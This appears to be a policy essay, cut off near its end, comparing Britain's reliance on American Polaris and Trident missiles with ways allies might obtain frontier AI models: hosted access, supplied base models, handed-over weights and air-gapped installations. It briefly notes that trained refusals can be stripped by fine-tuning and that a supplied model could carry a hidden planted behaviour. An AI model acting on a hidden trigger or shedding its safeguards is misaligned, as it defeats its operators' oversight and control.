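# The Polaris and Trident division of labour as a model for sharing frontier AI with allies

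## What the United States supplied, what Britain built, and how an AI system is layered

Britain's nuclear deterrent combines American ballistic missiles with submarines and warheads that Britain builds. The Royal Navy has carried the missiles since 1968, first Polaris and later Trident. Only the British Prime Minister can order the use of the warheads. The United States has supplied both missiles under the Polaris Sales Agreement, a treaty the two governments signed in Washington on 6 April 1963.

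America's allies face a comparable choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. American companies make the strongest of these models. An ally can rent them as a service that the supplier may alter or end, or it can spend very heavily on building its own. The nuclear precedent suggests a middle course in which an American supplier provides the expensive core, and Britain adapts it, sets the rules for its behaviour and runs it. The concern for sovereignty behind such proposals is already familiar in defence circles. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology at the expense of sovereignty, and that Britain can develop AI while keeping both its autonomy and the alliance.

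The nuclear force and an AI system can be compared on five questions: who makes each part, who holds it, who can inspect and change it, who decides on its use, and how long it keeps working once the supplier stops helping. For the nuclear force, public documents give fairly good answers to the first four. Published estimates of how long the force would last without the supplier's help range from months to a decade or more.

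### From Skybolt to Trident

The two countries worked on the atomic bomb together during the Second World War, until Congress stopped the collaboration with the McMahon Act of 1946. Britain continued alone, testing an atomic bomb in October 1952 and thermonuclear weapons in 1957 and 1958, according to the UK Government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*. In 1958, after Congress loosened the law, the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. That treaty is still in force and covers the nuclear side of the relationship, while the Polaris Sales Agreement covers the missiles.

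Britain had warheads by then, but no dependable way of delivering them. Officials worried that Soviet air defences would stop the Royal Air Force's V-bombers, and in 1960 the government cancelled Blue Streak, its own ground-launched missile, because an enemy might destroy it in its silo. In 1961 Britain joined Skybolt, an American programme for a missile that bombers could launch from a distance, and gave up further work on Blue Steel, the British equivalent. A year later the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because of its costs and delays, not because of any quarrel with Britain. This left Britain with a bomber force that was losing credibility and no replacement in development.

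Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and President John F. Kennedy met at Nassau in the Bahamas from 18 to 21 December 1962, and Kennedy agreed to supply Britain with Polaris, a missile launched from underwater by submarines. Britain assigned the new force to NATO, except where its government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake", in the words of the Nassau statement, as reproduced in the US Navy's *Polaris Sales Agreement*. The detailed treaty followed in April 1963. Polaris entered service five years later, in four Resolution-class submarines with 16 missiles each.

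The extension to Trident, usually dated to 1982, took two steps. In 1980 the British government chose the Trident I missile, also known as the C4, and the two countries amended the agreement to cover it. The United States then decided to develop and buy the more capable Trident II, or D5. In March 1982 Britain asked for that missile instead, largely because the United States was changing missiles and Britain expected long-term savings from operating the same one as the US Navy. HMS Vanguard made the first British Trident II patrol in December 1994. In 2006 the two governments agreed to keep their next submarines compatible as well, and the British Dreadnought class and the American Columbia class will share a launcher section, the Common Missile Compartment.

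### Who made which part

Under the treaty, which the UK Government presented to Parliament as the *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), the United States agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles "less warheads". It also agreed to supply the launching and handling systems, the submarines' navigation systems, and the fire control systems, which compute each missile's aim and ready it for launch. Britain agreed to provide the submarines and the warheads. The agreement excluded American reactor technology, and Britain also built the nuclear propulsion plant, according to *Polaris A-3P*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists. The same page lists British contractors for several of the systems the United States was to supply, including Vickers for the launchers and GEC for fire control, so British factories evidently did a fair amount of the work on them.

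Trident kept much the same division of labour. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) explains that Lockheed Martin builds and maintains the missiles. The fullest recent list of the equipment around them is in *We need an independent defence policy* (2026), a briefing from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which opposes the whole programme. The UK Government's guide *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2025) lists the British sites and firms.

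| Part | Polaris | Trident |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | United States | United States (Lockheed Martin) |
| Launch tubes and handling gear | United States | United States; a joint compartment for the Dreadnought class |
| Fire control | United States | United States (General Dynamics) |
| Submarine navigation | United States | United States (Lockheed Martin, for the Dreadnought class) |
| Warhead | Britain (Aldermaston) | Britain (the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Berkshire) |
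| Submarine | Britain (Barrow and Birkenhead) | Britain (Barrow) |
| Reactor | Britain | Britain (Rolls-Royce, Derby) |

The missile accounted for about a tenth of the cost of procuring Trident. The UK Government's 2006 White Paper on the future of the deterrent put the cost of the whole system at about £14.5 billion in the prices of the time, and the missile at about £1.5 billion. The rest included the American launch, fire control and navigation equipment, but judging by the estimates for the successor programme, the submarines took the largest share.

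That proportion understates the value of the missile, which Britain would find harder to replace than any other part of the purchase. Britain buys from a production line that the US Navy needs anyway, and under the Polaris terms it paid only a 5 per cent surcharge towards research and development. If it built its own missile, it would have to pay the full cost of design, testing and manufacture for a single small fleet. When the D5 needed work to stay in service, Britain joined the American life-extension programme for some £250 million, which ministers described as very significantly less than the cost of any alternative delivery system.

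Accounts conflict on whether Britain bought or leases the missiles. The 1963 treaty and Chatham House describe a purchase, while CND describes a lease, and the UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* describes a lease from a pool that Britain shares with the US Navy. Royal Navy submarines carry the missiles, which return to the United States every few years for scheduled maintenance. The treaty also entitled Britain to the blueprints and manuals it needed to install, operate and maintain the American equipment it bought, and to make parts for repair or modification.

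### Independence of operation and independence of procurement

Arguments over whether this force is independent tend to go unresolved because people use the word for two different things. The House of Commons Defence Committee (2006) separated them in a report on the future of Trident, writing that Britain had opted for independence of operation and France for "independence of acquisition", at a significantly higher cost to its defence budget. Independence of acquisition, or procurement independence, is the ability to build, maintain and replace a system without a foreign supplier. Operational independence is the ability to use the system without the supplier's consent or help at the time of use.

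British governments claim operational independence, and the claim is quite specific. In the 2006 White Paper the UK Government set out what it consists of:

- Only the Prime Minister can authorise use.
- The order to fire reaches the submarine through British codes and British equipment.
- All the command and control procedures are independent of the United States.
- The submarines can operate without the Global Positioning System, the American satellite network.
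- The missile makes no use of that network either, because it has inertial guidance: it works out its position by measuring its own movement from a known starting point.

Every item on the list removes a way for someone in Washington to stop a launch after London has decided on it. George Allison, the editor of the UK Defence Journal, adds that the system has no lock-out or veto control and a submarine needs no outside technical support to fire once it has left its base at Faslane.

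The same ministers did not claim independence in procurement, and argued that Britain should do without it. They judged that a deterrent from purely British sources would cost more than it was worth if its only purpose was to insure against a deep and lasting breakdown in relations with the United States, which they considered "highly unlikely". They added that the United States had never tried to exploit the supply relationship to influence British foreign policy.

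This reasoning is like deciding whether an insurance premium is worth paying, so it depends on how likely the United States is to withdraw its support. Some observers now think this is more likely than before. In March 2025, Chatham House described continued reliance on the United States as a risky option and said an American government might ignore the Mutual Defence Agreement, or threaten to, as leverage. British firing codes don't protect against such a threat, because a prime minister who could launch on any given day might still give way in an unrelated dispute to keep the maintenance going.

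In an internal UK Ministry of Defence minute, *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (1987), a senior staff officer answered a question about how easily the United States could reject its obligations. He wrote that Britain was becoming "increasingly dependent" on the United States for certain non-operational parts of the programme. He considered the treaty obligations as tight as Britain could reasonably expect, but saw no guarantee against an American administration ending them if it thought its own interests were suffering or judged British capabilities insufficient.

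That second condition had already affected American support. When Britain paused its nuclear tests in the 1960s, the United States withdrew support on all but basic technology. Fuller exchanges returned after Britain resumed testing. In the officer's account, Britain gained access to the nuclear side of Trident by showing that it could complete Chevaline, an improved Polaris warhead, by itself and by testing advanced designs underground. Britain's own competence thus helped keep the supply open, but it gave Britain little to bargain with. The officer could think of no British contribution that could have been used as leverage, since the United States had never depended on Britain to any significant extent.

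### The critics' case and the official reply

Critics say Britain depends on the United States much more than the official account suggests. CND points out that many aspects of the new British submarines follow American designs, and that the two navies have committed to a common launcher. Britain tests the missiles off Florida under American supervision. Even the British warhead resembles the American W76, and CND reports that the government has confirmed it contains American arming, fuzing and firing components, neutron initiators, a gas transfer system and an outer shell.

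Plesch made a similar criticism in *The Future of Britain's WMD* (2006), and the former foreign secretary Robin Cook summarised his finding as "all levels of the Trident system depend on US cooperation." In *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* (2026), the physicist Norman Dombey objects to the phrase "independent nuclear deterrent" because Britain rents its missiles from America. The issue has also moved into ordinary party politics. Dombey reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, told Keir Starmer in the Commons that Britain had to choose now between leasing new American missiles on the president's terms and building its own. Starmer replied that Davey did not know what his plan would cost or how it would work.

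CND also claims it is "inconceivable" that Britain would ever fire without prior American approval. This is a prediction about what politicians would do, and the briefing offers little evidence for it beyond the closeness of the two governments. It may well be right, but a country that would choose to consult its ally first is still in a different position from one whose weapon will not work until the ally agrees.

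The British government's answer to questions about Trident's independence has barely changed in two decades. The Defence Committee had asked the Ministry of Defence to clarify Trident's technical dependencies on the United States and to answer the argument that the deterrent was not truly independent. The UK Government's *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2006) disagreed with much of the evidence the Committee had heard. It repeated the points about British codes, British command procedures and the Prime Minister's sole authority, and promised that any successor system would be at least as operationally independent, but it did not itemise the American parts. In February 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told the Commons that the deterrent is "completely operationally independent" and that the government is putting £15 billion into the British warhead programme (Hansard,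 *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026).

The critics' and ministers' cases contradict each other less than either side implies. The critics' inventory is very good evidence about procurement, while the ministers' list concerns the minutes between a decision and a launch. That list can still be right even though the fire control computer is American-made, provided the computer works as documented. Outsiders have to take this on trust because the designs are secret. Britain's access to blueprints and long experience of maintaining the equipment make a hidden American veto less plausible, but do not rule it out.

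### How long Trident would last without American help

The more serious disagreement is about withdrawal time, which is how long the recipient can keep using a system after the supplier ends its support.

If the United States withdrew cooperation completely, the British nuclear capability would "probably have a life expectancy measured in months rather than years", according to the Trident Commission's final report, as quoted in a news story archived by News Sniffer. This well-known estimate comes from a cross-party inquiry organised between 2011 and 2014 by the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank. According to BASIC's *The Trident Commission*, the chairmen were a former Labour defence secretary, a former Conservative defence and foreign secretary and a former leader of the Liberal Democrats, which made the inquiry hard to dismiss as a campaign group.

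BASIC's *Trident report*, a summary of an article by Richard Norton-Taylor in *The Guardian*, says the deterrent would last "months at best", omitting the word "probably" from the original estimate. That qualifier is warranted because the commissioners had no classified briefings, as Medact's *Comments on the Trident Commission* notes, and the size of the British stock of spares is the sort of thing such a briefing would contain. However, several of them had run the Ministry of Defence or the armed forces, and presumably remembered some of what they had seen there.

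Allison estimates in the UK Defence Journal that the force could last far longer, several years and perhaps a decade or more, before the loss of American support seriously compromised it. He bases this on stockpiles, spare components, trained staff and maintenance skills within Britain, but gives no source for the number. RUSI's *UK urged to prepare for Donald Trump halting Trident partnership* (2025) reproduces a comment made to *The Times* in March 2025, in which the speaker also suggested a longer period but gave no figure. The speaker said Britain would have "a load of Trident missiles" in reserve, but at some point would need to make its own with somebody, at a cost that "would be excruciating".

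A rough calculation helps show which estimate is closer. Suppose every missile must return to the United States for service every *T* years, and the navy spreads the visits evenly. When support ends, the missiles will have between zero and *T* years left before their next service, so after *t* years a fraction 1 − *t*/*T* will still be in date. If *T* were five years (an assumption, since Chatham House gives only "every few years"), 80 per cent would be in date after one year and 40 per cent after three. Britain keeps one submarine on patrol at a time, so it could fill that boat from a shrinking stock for quite a while. A missile that has missed its service may also still fly, although the navy would be less confident that it will.

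Based on the missiles alone, this calculation suggests an answer of years. The answer would be months only if something else ran out sooner, such as a launch or fire control part for which Britain holds few spares, or if the United States kept the missiles that happened to be in its hands. Both are plausible. The calculation leaves them out, along with any American components that the warheads need, so it is only a modest reason to prefer the longer estimate.

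Even ten years might not be enough. In 2006 the UK Government thought it imprudent to assume that Britain could design, procure and deploy a successor to the Vanguard-class submarines within 14 years, and Britain already knows how to build submarines, but not submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Chatham House thinks buying French missiles could be quicker than developing British ones, but the two countries' systems have different technical foundations, and Britain would still depend on a foreign supplier. Withdrawal time is therefore probably shorter than replacement time, whichever estimate is correct, so a complete break with the United States would eventually leave a gap, though not immediately. Even on the Commission's figure, Britain would keep a working weapon through a crisis of several weeks, with some time to negotiate or look for another supplier.

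### How a frontier AI system is made and served

A frontier AI system also has parts that different organisations can supply. The bottom layer is the chips, specialised processors that developers install by the tens of thousands in data centres and use for base training. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the actual next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of predictions, the weights encode grammar, facts, computer code and a good deal of reasoning. The result is the base model, a large model that has completed its main, most general training but has not yet been adapted to particular uses.

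Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, a language or a set of rules. Developers show the model worked examples, or let it attempt problems and adjust its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Adapting a model to a specialised job can cost a tiny fraction of the cost of base training, although the leading companies now spend heavily on fine-tuning too.

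Safeguards, or the safety layer, limit what the model will do. Some are in the weights, because developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and monitoring that alerts staff to suspicious use. A recipient that gets a copy of the weights also gets the trained refusals, though it can usually remove them with further fine-tuning. It gets the filters and monitoring only if the supplier provides them too.

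Deployment means running the finished model for users. The operator loads the weights onto chips, which compute each answer. A frontier model needs many powerful chips working together, so the weights are of little use to a government that has nowhere to run them.

Whoever holds a model's weights can run and alter it, given enough chips. The weights are also easy to copy, because a trillion of them at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Under hosted access, the supplier keeps the weights, and the customer sends requests and receives answers over a network. The supplier can change the model or close the account at any time. Local deployment means running a supplied model on hardware in the recipient's own facilities. It can resemble either arrangement, since some suppliers hand the weights over outright and others lock them inside the equipment and keep the keys.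 With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights.

How quickly a supplier can withdraw a model depends on how it was shared. The supplier can end hosted access in minutes. A recipient with the weights, chips and competent staff can keep running the same model for as long as the hardware lasts, but it will get no further improvements from the supplier.

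## Which part of an AI system would be the missile and which the warhead

Polaris had an obvious place to divide the work, because the missile and the warhead were separate objects that different factories could make. An AI system has several. The American contribution could stop at the chips, at the base model or at a finished model, and the two countries would also have to settle whether Britain received the weights or only the answers. Four versions cover most of the possibilities:

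- **Base model supplied.** An American company trains the base model, and Britain does the fine-tuning and builds the safeguards.
- **Chips supplied.** Britain buys American chips and trains its own model on them.
- **Hosted access.** The supplier keeps the model, and Britain only rents its use.
- **Weights handed over.** An American company delivers a finished model, with its refusals already trained in, and Britain runs it in its own facilities.

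If a supplier provides the base model and Britain fine-tunes it, either could hold the result. A supplier can let customers fine-tune a model over a network without releasing the weights, in which case Britain would have built its warhead but the supplier would hold it. The table assumes instead that Britain receives the base model's weights.

| | Base model supplied | Chips supplied | Hosted access | Weights handed over |
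|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes each part? | US: base model. Britain: fine-tuning and safeguards | US: chip designs. Britain: the whole model | US: the model and its safeguards. Britain: the software that uses it | US: the finished model. Britain: the data centre |
| Who holds it? | Britain, with a copy in the US | Britain | The supplier | Britain, with a copy in the US |
| Who can inspect and change it? | Britain can test and retrain it, but did not see the original training | Britain, apart from the chips | The supplier; Britain can only test the answers | Britain, unless the supplier has locked the weights |
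| Who decides on its use? | Britain | Britain | Britain asks, and the supplier can refuse | Britain, within any licence terms |
| How long would it last without the supplier? | As long as the chips | As long as the chips | Minutes | As long as the chips, unless the supplier holds the keys |

Three of the answers in the last row depend on chips, because Britain would in practice run any frontier model on American-designed chips. Chips also fit the missile's role best. They carry out the calculations without determining what the model knows, the supplier cannot easily take them back, and they would be the hardest part of the system for Britain to replace.

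Scholars usually give chips a different role in the nuclear analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them compare chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium a state needs to build a bomb. One of the 43, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", proposes something fairly close to a supply arrangement. Its member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict essential inputs to countries outside the group.

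If Britain received only chips, it would still have to train a frontier model, an expense that a Polaris-style arrangement is supposed to spare it. Receiving a base model is therefore the more tempting option.

### The role-reversal objection

In Polaris, Britain made the warhead, the destructive part, and the United States supplied the missile. In an AI system, most of the capability is in the base model, which the United States would supply. The American part would therefore be the warhead, and British fine-tuning and safeguards would be more like the guidance and the safety catches.

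This follows from how developers make the models. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that training large networks with a great deal of computing power and data has worked better than coding human knowledge by hand. Developers then use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error form of fine-tuning, to teach models to solve harder and harder problems.

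Reinforcement learning makes the division more awkward, because it adds a lot of the skill in programming and mathematics that makes current models valuable. If the American company delivered its model before this stage, Britain would have to do the reinforcement learning itself, at great expense. If the company delivered it afterwards, even more of the capability would be American.

The reversal would matter most if the two countries fell out. If Britain lost access to American missiles, its warheads would still be nuclear weapons, and it could look for another way to deliver them. Losing access to the base model would leave Britain with a safety layer consisting of training examples, tests and filters. It could usefully apply these to another model, but the result would be only about as capable as that model.

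The United States sold Britain Polaris missiles without warheads, so it could help an ally without giving it an American nuclear weapon. With AI, Britain would be asking for the dangerous part, and the United States would have more reason to attach conditions or refuse.

A good reply to this objection is that a base model does rather little by itself. What it does in use depends on its fine-tuning, the data it can see, the tools it can operate and the authority its owner gives it. Suppose the Royal Navy fine-tunes a supplied model on secret sonar recordings and connects it to a fleet of underwater drones to find submarines. The supplier has the same base model but cannot use it to find those submarines, because it lacks the recordings and the drones. The navy also chooses whether the software may send a drone somewhere itself or only suggest this to an officer. Letting it send drones can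 turn an analyst's aid into part of a weapon, and the supplier might never learn which option Britain had chosen.

This argument is persuasive for specialised work that relies on secret data, but much less so for finding flaws in software, planning a long project or doing scientific research, where general ability matters most. British additions can direct a model towards such work, but they will seldom make it much better at it than the supplied training allows. The supplied part also differs from a missile without a warhead, because a capable model can write malicious code without any British additions.

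The reply also holds only if Britain would understand what it had received. Under the Polaris agreement it got blueprints and manuals. A model's weights are a complete record of the finished product, but Britain could learn very little from them about how it works. Brundage points out that developers use too much data for people to review carefully, and that researchers struggle to understand the systems' inner workings. Britain could therefore inherit a fault, or even a deliberately planted behaviour, and not find it in testing.

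On balance, the reply shows that Britain could command a system built on an American base model, but not that Britain would make the decisive part. The arrangement could offer operational independence similar to Trident's. But Britain would depend more on the United States for procurement than it does now, because the United States would supply the capability itself as well as the means of delivering it.

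### When the warheads stayed American

Before Polaris, the two countries tried the opposite arrangement, in which the United States supplied the bombs and Britain supplied the aircraft. Britain had only ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, and was about to have more bombers than bombs. Under Project E, which the two governments agreed in 1957, the United States stored bombs on RAF bases for British aircraft to carry in wartime. American personnel kept and maintained them in secure areas that British staff could not enter.

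American custody made the bombers less useful. Handing over the bombs added ten minutes to the bombers' reaction time. American guardians also had to stay with the weapons, so the RAF could not disperse those aircraft to other airfields, where they would have been harder to destroy. Above all, Britain planned to arm half of its V-bombers with American bombs, and it could not use that half without American permission. In July 1960 the Air Council, which ran the RAF, decided to phase out the American bombs by the end of 1962, when it expected to have enough British ones. Some units kept them longer, and the British Army had American nuclear shells on similar terms until 1992.

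The Thor missiles, which the RAF operated in eastern England from 1959 to 1963, followed the same principle. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) with Washington, Britain would own the missiles once its crews could operate them. Launching was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments", and the warheads stayed in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Each missile needed two keys, one held by an RAF officer to start it and one held by an American officer to arm the warhead.

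When the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, presented the agreement to the Commons, the Labour MP George Brown asked whether Britain would have complete rather than shared control if it made its own warheads for Thor. Sandys replied that the government had no such plan and was concentrating on a more advanced, all-British rocket, according to Hansard (1958). Britain later cancelled that rocket, Blue Streak, and put its own warheads on American missiles, roughly the arrangement Brown had asked about.

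The two-key system came under strain in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American strategic forces went to a higher state of alert than the RAF, so British and American officers responsible for the same missile were working under different orders. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told Britain in May 1962 that American support for Thor would stop after October 1964, and the RAF chose to disband the force early.

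NATO still shares nuclear weapons in this way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) traces the stockpile arrangements to a December 1957 proposal by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Several allies provide aircraft that can carry American bombs, and NATO says that the United States "maintains absolute control and custody" of the bombs it keeps in Europe.

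Britain is about to rejoin this arrangement while keeping Trident. *Farnborough 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the RAF expects the first of 12 F-35A fighters in the early 2030s and will arm them with the American B61-12 bomb. Fortune's *The UK is buying F-35 fighter jets capable of carrying nuclear weapons* (2025) says that using the bomb would require approval from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, the American president and the British prime minister. The UK Defence Journal reported that the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed to Parliament that the bombs will stay under American control and custody. Chatham House's *The UK purchase of F35As increases reliance on US systems* (2025) notes that Britain has no nuclear weapon of its own for the aircraft to carry.

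### Whether hosted access is nuclear sharing

Hosted access is much more like these arrangements than like Trident. The supplier keeps custody of the powerful part and can prevent its use, while the ally builds whatever surrounds it. A British department that has built software around a hosted American model is in much the same position as an RAF squadron that had its own bombers while the United States kept custody of the bombs.

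Unlike a bomb in American custody, which is useless until the president releases it, a hosted model works until the supplier stops it. This makes hosted access far more convenient for ordinary work, but it also makes the dependence easier to forget. A government may build many services around a model and remember only in a dispute that someone else can turn it off.

In some ways Thor gave Britain more than hosted access would. Britain could veto a launch from its own soil, but a hosted customer has no say over what the supplier does with the model elsewhere. The Thor agreement also ran for at least five years, after which either government could end it with six months' notice, and McNamara gave about thirty months' warning that support would end. An ally could ask for a similar notice period for hosted access, but the supplier would still be physically able to break the agreement by cutting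 off access within minutes.

Thor's closest equivalent in AI is local deployment with locked weights, where British staff would run the equipment but the supplier would hold the keys. An unlocked copy of the weights would go further than Project E, Thor or Polaris, none of which gave Britain an American warhead to keep.

Renting a model may also affect a national AI effort in the way Project E affected Britain's own weapons programme. When the United States offered much more powerful bombs in 1958, the Treasury immediately asked whether Britain could cancel the ones it was developing. But British designers learned a lot from an American bomb, the Mark 28. They developed their own version of its warhead, and a British bomb that used it cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the earlier bomb. Any ally that rents a frontier model will face the same question about cancelling its own work.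 It will have less chance to learn from the model than the British designers had to learn from the Mark 28, because it cannot study the weights.

Britain's plan to operate Trident and American bombs side by side suggests that a government could also combine arrangements for AI. It could use hosted models for most of its work and keep its own copy of a model, even a weaker one, for whatever it must be able to do during a quarrel with the supplier.

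### What scholars make of nuclear analogies

Critics have often objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and Hatz collects their reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also software, which is hard to detect. Private companies do most of the work on it, and its development is fast and unpredictable.

Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. Many of the works in the review use nuclear history to find concepts, identify policies that would fail or get ambitious ideas considered. These uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, but copying an institution does. The usual example is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Most of the studies that discuss it stress that fast-changing software is much harder to monitor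 than physical material. Copying a Polaris agreement clause by clause would run into similar problems, but the five questions can still show where an AI arrangement would leave an ally weaker than Trident does.

Hatz sorts the literature into four subjects: the early control of new technologies, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Supplying weapons to an ally is not one of them. The closest idea in the review is probably the "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues, which adapts the Non-Proliferation Treaty to let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with norms for its use and shared benefits. Hatz also repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about drawing lessons from a single case. The warning applies with some force to Polaris, which was one bargain between two countries that had built the first atomic bombs together.

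An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nuclear security is ultimately a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while the operators of advanced AI must also control a system that might act against their intentions. The Prime Minister's sole authority over Trident is clear-cut because a missile does nothing until someone launches it. Sole authority over a model that works for hours without supervision would give the Prime Minister less control, whoever had trained it.

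The same essay gives some support to the British side of the bargain, citing Jeffrey Ding's argument that a state's ability to absorb general-purpose technologies at scale often matters more than its ability to invent them. If he is right, an ally could gain a great deal by adapting and deploying an American base model well, though this would not make the arrangement any more secure.

The difference between missiles and model weights that most affects a supply agreement is that weights can be copied. Hatz notes that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and Kreps and colleagues contrast visible, countable nuclear hardware with code that its holder can copy or conceal. When the RAF's Thor missiles were flown back to the United States in 1963, American officials could count them as they arrived. A supplier that asked for its weights back could never be sure that Britain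 had kept no copy, so it would have to decide before delivery whether to trust Britain indefinitely.

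## American closed models run in British and European data centres

American AI companies run closed models, whose weights they don't release, in allied countries. They protect the weights with contracts, encryption and their own staff, and have mostly avoided having to decide whether to trust an ally with a copy. A company can serve its model over a network from a British data centre, which is still hosted access even though the chips are in Britain. It can also install the model inside a government facility, on machines with no internet connection, which is the closest AI equivalent to an American missile in a British submarine.

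### The Tech Prosperity Deal and Stargate UK

Britain's best-known attempt to host American models, Stargate UK, dates from President Trump's state visit in September 2025. During the visit the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, civil nuclear power, quantum technology and other fields, which techUK's *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) summarises. Its commitments on AI are mainly to cooperate. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* quotes a commitment to "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to helping American and British AI find users.

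The money was to come from American companies, which pledged £150 billion of investment of all kinds around the time of the visit. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* put the technology part at over £30 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

OpenAI announced Stargate UK the same week, with the chip designer Nvidia and the London data-centre company Nscale. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 in time. Its models would run on hardware in Britain for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services, finance and national security. OpenAI did not offer Britain the models' weights, and made no commitment about what would happen if the company left.

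Very little of Stargate UK exists. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation (Quartz, 2026). Copyright was a particular concern, according to Computer Weekly. Verdict reported that OpenAI did not go ahead with leasing the chips. In July, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had apparently not been to a key site before announcing the project.

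Nscale's other large British project, a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, is also in difficulty. It was due to open in 2027, and was planned to hold 23,040 Nvidia GPUs, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). Microsoft, the only customer Nscale had announced, pulled out in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). The site may have to wait until the 2030s for enough electricity. Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reported that Nscale remains committed to the project.

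The United States suspended the memorandum on 16 December 2025, three months after signing it. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, attributes this to disputes over Britain's Digital Services Tax, food safety standards and Online Safety Act. Washington used technology as leverage, as some observers fear it could with Trident. The suspension didn't cut off access to any model, because the memorandum covered cooperation and didn't supply models. But it does suggest how an American administration might treat a more important agreement.

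### Sackley's "delegated custody" and the case for the deal

Even a finished Stargate UK would have given Britain little control over the models. In *Britain Doesn't Need a $1 Trillion Company; It Needs a Trillion-dollar System*, Sackley (2025), a technology policy specialist at the University of Southampton, argues that the country gains only "delegated custody", because the weights, the timing of updates and the governance of safety all stay under American control. Sackley says the two sides explicitly agreed to this, but quotes no clause. That omission does little to weaken the argument, since hosted access normally works this way.

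An OpenAI model hosted in the North East of England would not have been in British custody, just as the American bombs on RAF bases under Project E were not.

The government's public case was mostly economic. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the deal a "generational" advance in the relationship and promised benefits for jobs, innovation, healthcare and science, according to Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*. There was also a strategic case. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes an expectation, built up over two decades, that closeness to Washington gives Britain access to frontier technology, shared intelligence, investment and influence at the highest level. *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* is critical of the deal but accepts part of this reasoning. It argues that direct competition with the United States and China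 is futile for a country of Britain's size, and that the deal could help secure lasting access to the leading American labs.

This argument is close to the one ministers made in 2006 for relying on an American missile, and it is reasonable if Britain can't build a frontier model at a tolerable cost. But Stargate UK would not have given Britain a supply treaty or possession, both of which it has with Trident.

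Having the chips in Britain would still have been useful, because they would have stayed if OpenAI had left a working site. Nscale could then have rented them to another developer or run an open-weight model on them. Britain would have depended less on foreign computing power, but just as much on a foreign model. In *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), the law firm Hogan Lovells asked who would control the models and whether anyone would have a "kill switch". The supplier of a hosted model can shut off access wherever the chips are. Hosted models sometimes stop working for their users, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026.

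Several critics would rather change how the British state buys AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge asks whether Britain's plans amount to sovereignty or "managed dependence". It observes that public services default to established technology companies, which leaves British AI firms without large, reliable customers. Sackley would reserve 5 per cent of the health service and defence budgets for domestic suppliers. That could well help British companies grow, but if they built their products on hosted American models, the government would still depend indirectly on the same few suppliers.

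Germany has tried to put a German company between its public bodies and American suppliers. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public bodies that they planned to launch in 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run it in German data centres, using Microsoft's cloud technology, and SAP planned to provide 4,000 GPUs for AI work. A German operator would make it harder for an American company to interrupt the service directly, but Germany would still need support from OpenAI for the model and from Microsoft for the cloud software it runs on.

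### How a disconnected installation works

Google sells a more self-contained arrangement, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, in which no network connects the machines to the outside world. The UK Ministry of Defence bought it in September 2025 for £400 million, according to Google Cloud (2025), which said it would hire a dedicated team in Britain to manage the technology. Two months later, NATO's communications agency signed a contract worth several million dollars for the same product, which Google Cloud (2025) said would support the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre.

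Google began offering its Gemini models on the system in 2025. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first closed frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic did not then offer this for their latest models.

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* sets out how an installation comes together:

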